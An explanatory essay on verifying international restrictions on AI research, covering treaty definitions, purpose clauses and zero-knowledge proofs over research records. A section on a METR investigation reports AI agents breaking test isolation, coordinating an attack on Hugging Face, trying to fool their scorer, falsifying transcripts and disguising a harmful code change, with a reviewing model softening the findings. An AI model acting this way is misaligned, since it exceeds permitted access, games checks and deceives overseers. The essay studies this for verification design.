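# Can confidentiality-preserving queries establish that AI research was prohibited?

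## Restricted AI research and the records a verifier would question

Several proposed international agreements would slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems, and some would forbid certain kinds of research as well as limit computing power. Each signatory will want to know whether the others comply. Much AI research now passes through AI agents, programs built on language models that write code and run experiments with limited human direction, and the computers that run them can log everything they do. These logs are an obvious place to look for a breach, but they also contain companies' trade secrets and sometimes military work. Designers of verification schemes have therefore proposed confidentiality-preserving queries, which give the questioner only an agreed answer about a secret record, often a single yes or no. It is unclear whether such a short answer can establish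 that a piece of research was prohibited.

### Why the draft agreement restricts research

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the full text of a draft treaty. MIRI is a Berkeley research organisation that favours a long halt. The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections.

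One of the draft's two pillars is control over chips and training. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be housed in a monitored facility.

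The draft's other main measure is a restriction on research, which exists because better algorithms can advance capabilities even when computing power is limited. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own. A different approach to AI might also need far less computing power from the start.

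Chip monitoring would miss much of the research that produces such gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the draft's first author, cites a finding by his colleague Peter Barnett that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the draft's threshold for a monitored cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But he also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious research programme would eventually need bigger runs, which are easier to see.

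Article VIII of the draft sets out what the research pillar covers:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly raise capabilities or greatly cut the resources needed
- methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites or slipping under the thresholds
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A Research Controls division within the technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but the home state must monitor it and open it to the division's review. Prohibited research is banned, and states may not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could revise the boundaries of both classes as the field changes, though where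 those boundaries should be is disputed.

In the draft, "restricted" covers both classes. Scher's later paper uses "restricted research" for the prohibited class alone, and the term has that narrower meaning from here on. The controlled class makes a verifier's work harder because an organisation licensed for controlled research will legitimately have the same kinds of experts, experiments and files as one that is breaking the rules.

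### What research agents do and what they leave behind

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft when automated research was mostly a prospect. In their notes, they judged that the AI systems existing as of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through their own work. They also acknowledged that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing model is not doing dangerous research.

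That second problem has since become more pressing. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures about its own operations. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reported that the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A model "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

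Anthropic produced these figures about itself, and Claude did much of the measuring, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and models had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level of automation. The procedure is still interesting because a language model read confidential research records and the public received a number.

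A research record is the stored trace of such work. Scher's proposals mention most of its likely parts: user prompts, the model's tool calls and outputs, code changes, experiment logs, research documents and meeting notes. If an agent were assigned to make a training program use less memory, its record might hold the original instruction, its notes on possible approaches, each code edit, the commands that launched the test runs, the resulting measurements and a closing summary for the human supervisor. A human researcher who had the same idea on a walk might leave a much smaller record. The fuller record makes automated research attractive to a verifier, although, as Scher points out, AI systems are also far easier to copy and hide than people are.

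### Scher's catalogue of verification methods

Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms that governments could use to check that nobody is doing restricted research, and sorts them by target. Eight concern covert projects and include whistleblower channels, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve concern declared organisations, which have identified themselves to the verifier as able to do restricted research. These include resident auditors, mandatory record-keeping, AI-assisted code review and the registration of research plans in advance. Five apply to chips whose location the verifier already knows, such as running classifiers over the prompts and outputs of the models on them, or inspecting training runs for new methods. The last three aim to stop capable models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading. Scher marks five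 of the 28 as useful for confidence but not verification in the ordinary sense. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against covert projects, and automated review to work best with declared organisations. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Confidentiality-preserving queries cannot help there, because they require a known party and a record to query. They are suited to declared organisations and declared chips, though incomplete coverage is a concern even there. Many AI companies already run classifiers over their models' traffic to detect prohibited uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to those uses, but much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring is comprehensive.

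In his catalogue, Scher sets aside the question of which research an agreement should ban. That is reasonable in a survey of methods, but several of the methods depend on the answer. A classifier for restricted research needs a definition of it, and Scher notes that most realistic definitions would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips are doing.

### What the two sides fear

The verifier is the state or international body that checks whether the rules were followed. The inspected party, which cryptographers would call the prover, is the state or company whose records the verifier queries.

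The verifier fears an undetected breach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A state that keeps the rules could therefore fall behind a cheating rival before it learns of the cheating, so it has little reason to accept an assurance without evidence. According to the draft, each of the two powers will probably assume that the other is hiding chips.

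The inspected party fears theft. Its record may contain unpublished algorithms, and the surrounding systems hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Algorithms are especially exposed because, as Scher observes, an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge, and an inspector could memorize it. Militaries and intelligence agencies may object to any monitoring of their data centres. They have some cause, because the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may report only what is pertinent to the agreement, but everything they report reaches the rival government.

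A recent case shows how strong this fear is even when no rival state is involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation and extensive access. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

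Each side also has reason to distrust the equipment. The inspected party controls the machines that write its logs and could alter them, while a monitoring device brought by the verifier might copy more than it should. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list untrusted suppliers in the chip supply chain among the severe security challenges for any scheme that relies on features built into the chip. They therefore look for devices that both sides have vetted and for several independent layers of evidence, so that verification does not depend on any single device.

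### Four technical terms

Four tools recur in proposals for questioning a secret record.

A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record's content without revealing it. The inspected party feeds the record and a secret random string into a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number, and gives the verifier that number. If the party later produces the record and the string, the verifier repeats the calculation, and the numbers won't match if the record has been altered. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes a data-centre design that uses the same idea. A device on the cables hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes offsite. Auditors never hold the data, but they can challenge the owner to send it again and check that the hashes match.

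A zero-knowledge proof shows that a precisely stated claim about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The claim might be that the record behind a given commitment lists fewer than 10^22 training operations. The inspected party computes the proof from the record, and the verifier checks the proof with a separate calculation that doesn't require access to the record.

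A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that shields the programs and data inside it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. A program in an enclave could read an entire research record and release only an answer.

Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which program it has loaded. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier who has inspected and approved a program can compare its hash with the signed one to tell whether the answer came from that program.

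### Computation, content and purpose

A verifier could ask three kinds of question about a research record. Suppose a company's agents spend a week on a method that halves the memory needed to train a model for reading medical scans.

The verifier might ask whether the chips ran the declared training program for the declared number of operations. It might also ask what the record contains, such as whether any training code departs from a list of approved methods or whether any prompt mentions a general-purpose model. Or it might ask what the work was for. The company might have wanted a better scan reader, or it might have used the scan reader as a cheap, innocent-looking testbed for a method it meant to use on a general-purpose system. The code, experiments and operation counts could be identical in both cases.

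Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that models and outputs came about as claimed, checking that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, and ruling out undeclared computing. Their framework covers computation and content but not purpose, and they say that someone must separately work out whether a technical rule serves the policy behind it.

A purpose verdict is a finding about what research was for. Whether a confidentiality-preserving query can support one depends heavily on how far an agreement makes purpose the test. Article VIII of the draft mostly describes what research would bring about, which is different from the researcher's aims.

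## What makes a piece of research prohibited

Negotiators could define prohibited research in four ways. They could limit the computing power a project uses, name methods that nobody may study, ban work done for a certain purpose, or ban work whose effect a competent researcher would have foreseen. A verifier would need different evidence under each rule, and the same project can be legal under some rules and illegal under others.

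### Forty experiments, three histories

Suppose a company's agents run 40 small training experiments on a change that lets models learn from less data.

In version A, the company wants to remove hazardous knowledge from its models, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. It can delete the relevant documents from the training data and retrain. But deleting them thoroughly also removes a lot of harmless biology, which makes the model worse. This loss would be smaller if the model learned more from each remaining document.

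In version B, the company wants to build a stronger general-purpose model and is running short of good training text.

In version C, the work begins as A, and the safety team files its report. Four months later another team finds the report and uses the method for B.

The training code, data and results are identical in all three. The tests at the end of each run could be identical too. A team doing A would measure general ability to see how much the deletion had cost, and a team doing B might check for hazardous knowledge as a routine step before release. The differences lie in the material around the experiments:

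| Part of the record | A: remove hazardous knowledge | B: build a stronger model | C: begins as A, reused for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and results of the 40 runs | Same | Same | Same |
| Instruction that started the work | Hazardous knowledge | General ability | Hazardous knowledge |
| Agents' notes and closing summary | Effects of deletion | Prospects for a stronger model | Effects of deletion |
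| Recipient of the result | Safety team | General-model team | Safety team, then general-model team |
| Next large training run | Filtered model | Stronger model | Filtered model, then stronger model |

When the fortieth run ends, the records of A and C are identical. Nobody in the company has thought of reusing the method yet, so no question about those records could distinguish A from C. The evidence appears months later in another team's files, and a verifier would find it only by tracking the method's use after the project had closed.

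On that day, A and B differ mostly in text that the company's own staff and agents wrote. If the company expected an inspection, it could put A's instruction at the top of B's work.

### Counting operations and naming methods

Under a quantity rule, the verifier only has to count the operations the chips performed. Chip logs, power measurements or a rerun of the workload can support that count. If each experiment takes 2 × 10^19 operations, A, B and C are all legal. Each run is 500 times smaller than the 10^22 operations at which monitoring begins in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and all 40 together would occupy 16 H100 chips for about 14 hours, on the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

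The small-scale innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Scher mentions each took less than roughly 10^21 operations. A quantity limit low enough to catch such work would also catch a lot of harmless research. The draft applies its limits to single training runs. If negotiators applied them to whole programmes instead, the verifier would have to decide which runs belonged together, which depends partly on their purpose.

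Under a content rule, whether research is prohibited depends on its method. An inspector uses the code as evidence and compares it with a catalogue of known techniques. Under the draft, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and would treat a novel method as a sign of restricted research. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could do this for research code and release only a finding such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". The finding would be the same for A, B and C because all three contain the same new method.

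Content rules have worked in other fields. Scher and colleagues mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out particular experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. A biologist can usually tell whether an experiment does that. A list of banned AI methods would be harder to write because it can't include methods that nobody has invented yet. A ban on every new method would cover too much, so Scher's version of the check for large training runs allows new algorithms that are irrelevant to frontier AI. Someone then has to judge whether an algorithm is relevant, which depends on its effects.

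### Judging the effect in advance

Under Article VIII of the draft, whether research is restricted depends mainly on its effect. The article covers research that "would materially advance toward ASI", and a new training method meets that test only if the gain is large. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues go further and want the ban to cover any work that *might* raise a model's abilities or make training more efficient. They also point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more data-efficient algorithms have yet to be found. The 40 experiments fall under the restriction in every version if the commentary's reading is used, but under the article's own wording the answer depends on the size of the gain.

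To apply a foreseeable-effect rule, a verifier needs the results that the team had at the time, an estimate of what the method would do at larger scale, and a sense of what a competent researcher would have concluded from them. The estimate is the least reliable of these, since Scher calls predicting the downstream effects of research "inherently difficult" and cites work finding that several of the most consequential algorithmic innovations help by different amounts at small and large scales. Forty small experiments might not show how the method would perform at large scale. A larger run would, but if the method were powerful, that run would be the research the agreement was meant to stop.

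Outsiders are in a worse position than the company. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress (an American think tank) and colleagues, says that people outside the frontier companies poorly understand how better data, better algorithms and larger models each contribute to AI progress. It still favours a rule of this type. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the policy would push companies to move resources away from "the most risky research" and towards making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Somebody would have to rank projects by risk, using information that, by the paper's own account, mostly stays inside the companies.

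A verifier could also wait and test the finished models. An unexplained jump in ability would suggest that someone had found a better method. Scher treats such a jump as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because the field has no strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from the inputs to its development.

Of the four rules, only a purpose rule separates A from B. A competent team doing A would foresee that its method could help a general-purpose model, even though it had no interest in building one.

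Whether an agreement should separate them is a policy choice, but banning every project that might make training more efficient could also ban some of the work needed to end the halt. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until, among other things, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of success. Yet the exemption in Article VIII for specific applications does not mention safety research. Negotiators could license such work as controlled research, redraft the rule so that purpose no longer mattered, or write an exemption for safety and accept that someone must judge each project's purpose.

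### Purpose in weapons treaties

Purpose clauses have a long history in arms control. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and amount fit that purpose. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or holding germs and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as protection or disease prevention, justifies their type and amount.

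The chemical clause refers to what the holder intends, and the biological clause refers to what peaceful purposes could justify. In practice, both tie purpose to things an inspector can measure. If a laboratory claims to be testing gas masks, a few grams of nerve agent fit the claim, but several tonnes don't. Weapons inspectors have inferred purpose from such mismatches.

A similar comparison would work for part of the running case. Forty small experiments fit the claim that a team is studying how to remove hazardous knowledge, but a very large training run on unfiltered data doesn't. The comparison doesn't work for an algorithm, though, because the method in the safety team's report is the same few lines of code whether the company uses it once on a filtered model or on everything it trains afterwards. Before the large run begins, the verifier has no amount to compare with the stated purpose.

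Danger is also harder to separate from usefulness in AI than in some weapons. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) said that nuclear weapons very clearly have a dangerous purpose, whereas AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful and useful. He called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

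For their draft's article on research, Scher and colleagues look mainly to a different precedent, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Even data that a private researcher created by accident was secret from the start. This is a content rule, so it applies regardless of the intentions of whoever wrote the data down. Such a rule is weak in borderline cases, which the draft would leave to the Research Controls division.

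### Whose purpose, and over what period

Even a clearly drafted purpose clause leaves open whose purpose counts. A researcher might tell the agents only to reduce the amount of data a model needs to reach a given score. The agents would then write only about that score in their notes, in both A and B. If only the agents' purpose counted, a company could avoid the prohibition on every project by giving its agents narrow instructions.

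The researcher who wrote the instruction knows more about the purpose of the work, but perhaps not everything. She may sincerely be working on hazardous knowledge while the executive who approved her budget is thinking about the next general-purpose model. The organisation's purpose is the most relevant to an agreement between states, but it is also the hardest to find in an agent's logs. It would appear in budgets, product plans and meeting minutes. A large company may also have several purposes at once.

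Scher and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by placing the duties on states, including a duty to prevent prohibited research by anyone in their jurisdiction. They give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government is responsible for the part on its territory, and nobody has to establish who had the forbidden aim. They mention intent only in a footnote, where they raise the possibility of extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI". This division seems sensible because a finding that a state broke the rules could rest on what happened, while a criminal court, which can question witnesses, could consider what an individual intended.

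The period the verifier judges matters as much as the person. A single run out of the 40 has hardly any purpose beyond producing a number. A programme has a purpose of its own, but that purpose can change, as it does in version C. If the verifier judges each project separately, C consists of a legal project followed by an illegal one. If the verifier judges the whole programme, the safety team's work becomes prohibited even though it was legal when they did it.

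Article IX of the draft would help with C. It requires each state to set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. If the safety team's results showed a dramatic saving, the team would have to report the method, whatever its aim had been. The verifier could then ask when the team knew the size of the saving and whether it reported the method. Dated experiment results are better evidence on those questions than on what anyone intended.

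Scher's proposal for registering research plans in advance would also help. The second team would have to register its reuse of the method. If the authorities approved the plan, the mistake would be theirs. If the team evaded registration, that would itself be a flagrant violation. The company would still describe its own aims, but it would have to do so before the work began, and its later actions could contradict that description.

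### Can anyone separate safety research from capability research?

A purpose exemption for safety research depends on safety research being a recognisable category, and researchers disagree about whether it is. Some argue that alignment concerns how well people can direct a system rather than what the system can do. A model might also keep its abilities in a new situation while losing the goals its developers gave it, so progress on either capability or alignment wouldn't guarantee progress on the other. Critics reply that people prefer competent assistants, so training a model to satisfy human preferences mostly makes it more competent.

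Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace this argument with a measurement. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and computed the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This gave each model one capability score and accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, with 100% meaning identical rankings.

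Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that the field used as an alignment test, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two alignment tests were about as closely related to general capability as one capability test is to another. Ren and colleagues call the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing." They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, so reviewers would probably struggle to classify a research plan before seeing its results.

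They do not conclude that the two are inseparable. They propose defining safety research as work on goals that can be separated from general capability by measurement, and they note that some methods have made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. The models they tested are now old, and the results compare benchmark scores across finished models. A larger model tends to do better at almost everything, so a high correlation does not show what a particular technique contributes.

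Under their definition, the label in the running case depends on whether one evaluates the method or the whole programme. A method for learning from less data raises general ability when measured alone, so it counts as capability research even in A. If it is measured together with the deletion of hazardous documents, general ability might stay the same while dangerous knowledge falls, which would count as safety progress.

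A correlation between benchmarks does not show whether people would agree about a given project. A better test for a treaty would be to give the same research records to reviewers from rival states and count how often they chose the same label. If they often disagreed even with full access to the records, limiting them to query results would not make their verdicts more reliable.

### Stated reasons as evidence

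The records that agents leave often include their reasons. Many current models produce a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before acting. A verifier who could read it might learn both which experiment an agent chose and why.

How strong this text is as evidence depends on what it contains. A chain of thought in which an agent plans to disguise a prohibited project is strong evidence, because the company gains nothing by inventing it. A note that the work is for safety is much weaker, because it is easy to write and a guilty company would want to write it. Scher has a similar view of signed statements by employees. He suggests that five or more people from different divisions could periodically declare that no restricted research is under way or planned, but he expects this to be cheap and ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

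An agent's reasoning may also be sincere and still unhelpful, if nobody told the agent what the project was for.

### METR's reading of agents' motives

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn with unusually good access. It covers, among other things, why OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

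Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They could also question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data. A confidentiality-preserving query would release far less information.

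METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that would score the test, and less by a wish to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way and were looking for a general method of fooling the scorer. For a closer look, METR had AI models tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

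| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags overlap, and agents received between three and four on average. When the tagging model was limited to one primary motive per agent, it labeled around 60% as seeking the scorer and roughly 30% as seeking solutions or transcripts. METR thought that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's transcript for what it revealed about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. A verifier who demanded a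 single purpose from such a record would get an oversimplified answer.

The case also shows that the same work can have different purposes at different levels. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' abilities. The written instructions restricted the agents to one specified weakness in each target. The agents were trying to pass, and some were acting on assignments from other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Anyone who read only one of those nine agents' transcripts would have had trouble seeing what the work was for.

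METR describes its findings on motives as tentative. The investigators did not have time to inspect the 100 classifications in detail. They relied heavily on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts, and some of the attacking agents had been instances of the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful code change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. The investigators considered this plainly malicious and deceptive, but the first model's write-up did not make that clear. A second model, asked to check, wrote that the first might have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was. METR saw no specific evidence that the models were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

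Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7% of them, the agent had falsified some entries to show different actions from the ones it had taken. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

The tampering happened because the agents had come to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. OpenAI had set up no such check, but at least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. A treaty that relied on purpose verdicts would create a real check of this kind, which would give companies a reason to alter their records too.

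The agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their chains of thought, and METR isn't sure why. One of its guesses is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned to assume that scorers ignore them. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because no reward had depended on it, and it could become less informative once verdicts depend on it.

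## What a zero-knowledge proof can say about a research record

A zero-knowledge proof establishes a claim of the form "I know a secret w such that C(x, w) = y". C is a program that both sides can read. The public input x might contain the commitment to a research record and the limit being checked. The secret w, which cryptographers call the witness, is the record itself. The answer y could be 1 for "under the limit" and 0 for "over it".

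To make a proof, the inspected party first translates C into a long list of equations. It then convinces the verifier that it has values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations, without revealing those values (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). A valid proof shows only that the values satisfy the equations as written, so it can be valid even if the equations don't capture what the negotiators meant.

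### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is red. Ben holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times.

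Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier. If the colours differ, Anna gets every answer right. Likewise, a company whose record satisfies C can always produce a proof that passes.

Soundness means that a dishonest prover almost always fails. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and she would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. The chance of cheating successfully is much smaller in modern proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for proving the outputs of language models and puts the chance that a false claim passes at about 1 in 2^103.

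Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Ben knows whether he swapped the balls, so if the colours differ he can predict each of Anna's answers and could have written out the whole conversation himself. More generally, cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if someone without the secret could fake a convincing copy of everything the verifier sees.

A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a few values computed from the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model.

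### One query, step by step

Suppose the parties want to know whether the 40 training runs in the running case together used fewer than 10^22 operations. (The true total is 8 × 10^20.)

1. The company closes the record and sends the verifier a commitment to it.
2. The parties agree on C. The program recomputes the commitment from the record and stops if the two don't match. It then reads the operation count in each run's log, adds the counts and returns 1 if the total is below 10^22.
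3. The company runs C on its record, gets 1, and computes a proof from the intermediate values.
4. The verifier runs a checking program on the commitment, C, the answer and the proof.

A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a total without reading the record. Suppose there are 2^20 log entries, about a million, and the company claims that they add up to v. The company states the total of each half of the list, and the verifier checks that the two totals add up to v. The verifier then picks a random number r, and the company blends the halves into one list by adding 1 − r times each entry in one half to r times its partner in the other. If the company lied about v, it also lied about at least one of the halves, and its claimed total for the blended list will be wrong for every value of r except possibly one. In Sable, r has about 2^124 possible values. Repeating this for 20 rounds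 leaves a single number, which the verifier checks against the commitment. The commitment has to be of a kind that the company can open at that one point. A zero-knowledge version adds random masks, because the half totals would otherwise leak information.

The second step can go wrong because these proofs use clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to zero at a fixed prime. In Sable the prime is 2,130,706,433, so a total of 2,130,706,438 is treated as 5. A carelessly written version of C could therefore pass a project whose total is far over the limit. Solberg attaches bounds to every equation to rule this out. Cryptographers from both sides would have to check C for such mistakes before relying on it.

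At the end, the verifier knows that the company holds a record that matches the commitment and that the logged operations total fewer than 10^22. It doesn't know the exact total, the number of runs or the method. The company learns only what the verifier asked.

The verifier also doesn't know whether the logs are true or complete. A company that invented its logs before committing to them could prove things about the invented logs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the replies of commercial AI services, notes a similar limit. Its proofs are about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what".

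Devices outside the company's control could make the commitments instead, as in the cable-hashing design that MIRI describes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a similar scheme in which the verifier could challenge random samples of the traffic. Its preferred method is to examine those samples in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

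Only the inspected party can make the proof, because only it has the record. If the total had been above 10^22, the company could have proved that too, but it would have had no reason to. In practice, the verifier receives either a proof of compliance or no proof. An agreement could treat a missing proof as a violation, but that wouldn't prove that the research was prohibited.

### Claims that can be written as a program

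Several useful claims about a research record fit the form:

- **A known model produced an output.** The company commits to the model's weights, and C recomputes the output from the prompt. Sable does this, as does FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026.
- **Training stayed under a compute cap.** According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proofs of this kind.
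- **A file is in the record.** If the company hashes its files in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and continues until one hash is left, it can prove that a given file is among a million with about 20 hashes.
- **A training step used the declared data.** Xia and colleagues list systems that prove individual steps of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model.
- **A finished model reaches a stated score.** *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does this for inputs that an auditor chooses, at a cost that doesn't depend on the length of the training.

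Even these claims need exact wording. Song's system checks random samples of the computation, and at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the committed work in every reply and still pass. A verifier told only that "the model ran" would overestimate what the check had shown. Song discloses this limit and lets users tighten the threshold, which adds overhead.

Honest companies can also fail to produce a proof. FlashProve covers a version of a model that uses only whole numbers, whereas AI services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched its highest-ranked token (a word or part of a word) at every position. Under an exact-match rule, a company that ran the declared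 model in the usual way could not have proved those replies, so a missing proof would be poor evidence of guilt.

Before a zero-knowledge proof can address the claim "This was capability research", someone has to write the claim as a program. A first attempt might return 0 if the instruction that started the work mentions general ability. The program's output would be easy to prove, but the company could easily defeat the check because it writes the instruction. A better program might also check which team received the result, but negotiators would have to agree that the recipient determines the purpose. Each refinement replaces purpose with something a program can measure.

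*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) calls this problem a "semantic gap". It argues that proving that a codebase implements the algorithm in a paper differs in kind from proving a mathematical statement, because such properties are often subjective and unstructured, and too hard to compute inside a proof. The difficulty of computing them is now a weaker objection, since developers can prove what a large language model outputs when it reads a text, but the properties are still often subjective.

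Refining C also cannot distinguish safety work that another team later repurposes from safety work that is never repurposed, because the two records are identical when the project closes.

### Proving what a classifier answered

Negotiators could avoid writing a definition by agreeing on a classifier. A language model that classifies a record as "permitted" or "prohibited" is a program, so it can be part of C.

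The two sides would test a classifier model together, then fix its weights and written instructions and keep a hash of both. The public input x would contain that hash and the commitment to the research record. C would check the record against its commitment, run the classifier on it and return the verdict. If the classifier chose its words partly at random, the two sides would also have to fix the random seed, which Sable's proofs can cover.

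A zero-knowledge proof would settle several disputes that could otherwise ruin an inspection. The company couldn't substitute a more lenient classifier, edit the record after committing to it or misreport the answer. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the company's computers, and it could write its own checking software, which is useful because even good checking software may contain errors. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, its machine-checked protocol and the code that runs all match.

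But the proof would establish only that f(R) = "permitted", where f is the classifier and R is the record. The agreement requires that the research was in fact permitted. To conclude that from the proof, the verifier also needs evidence that f is usually right about records like R. Cryptography can't supply this evidence, which has to come from testing the classifier on cases where people already know the answer. A classifier that answered "permitted" to every record would produce equally valid proofs. The 1 in 2^103 chance of error covers only false claims about what the classifier answered, so a classifier that misses one prohibited project in ten will still miss one in ten when a proof accompanies each answer.

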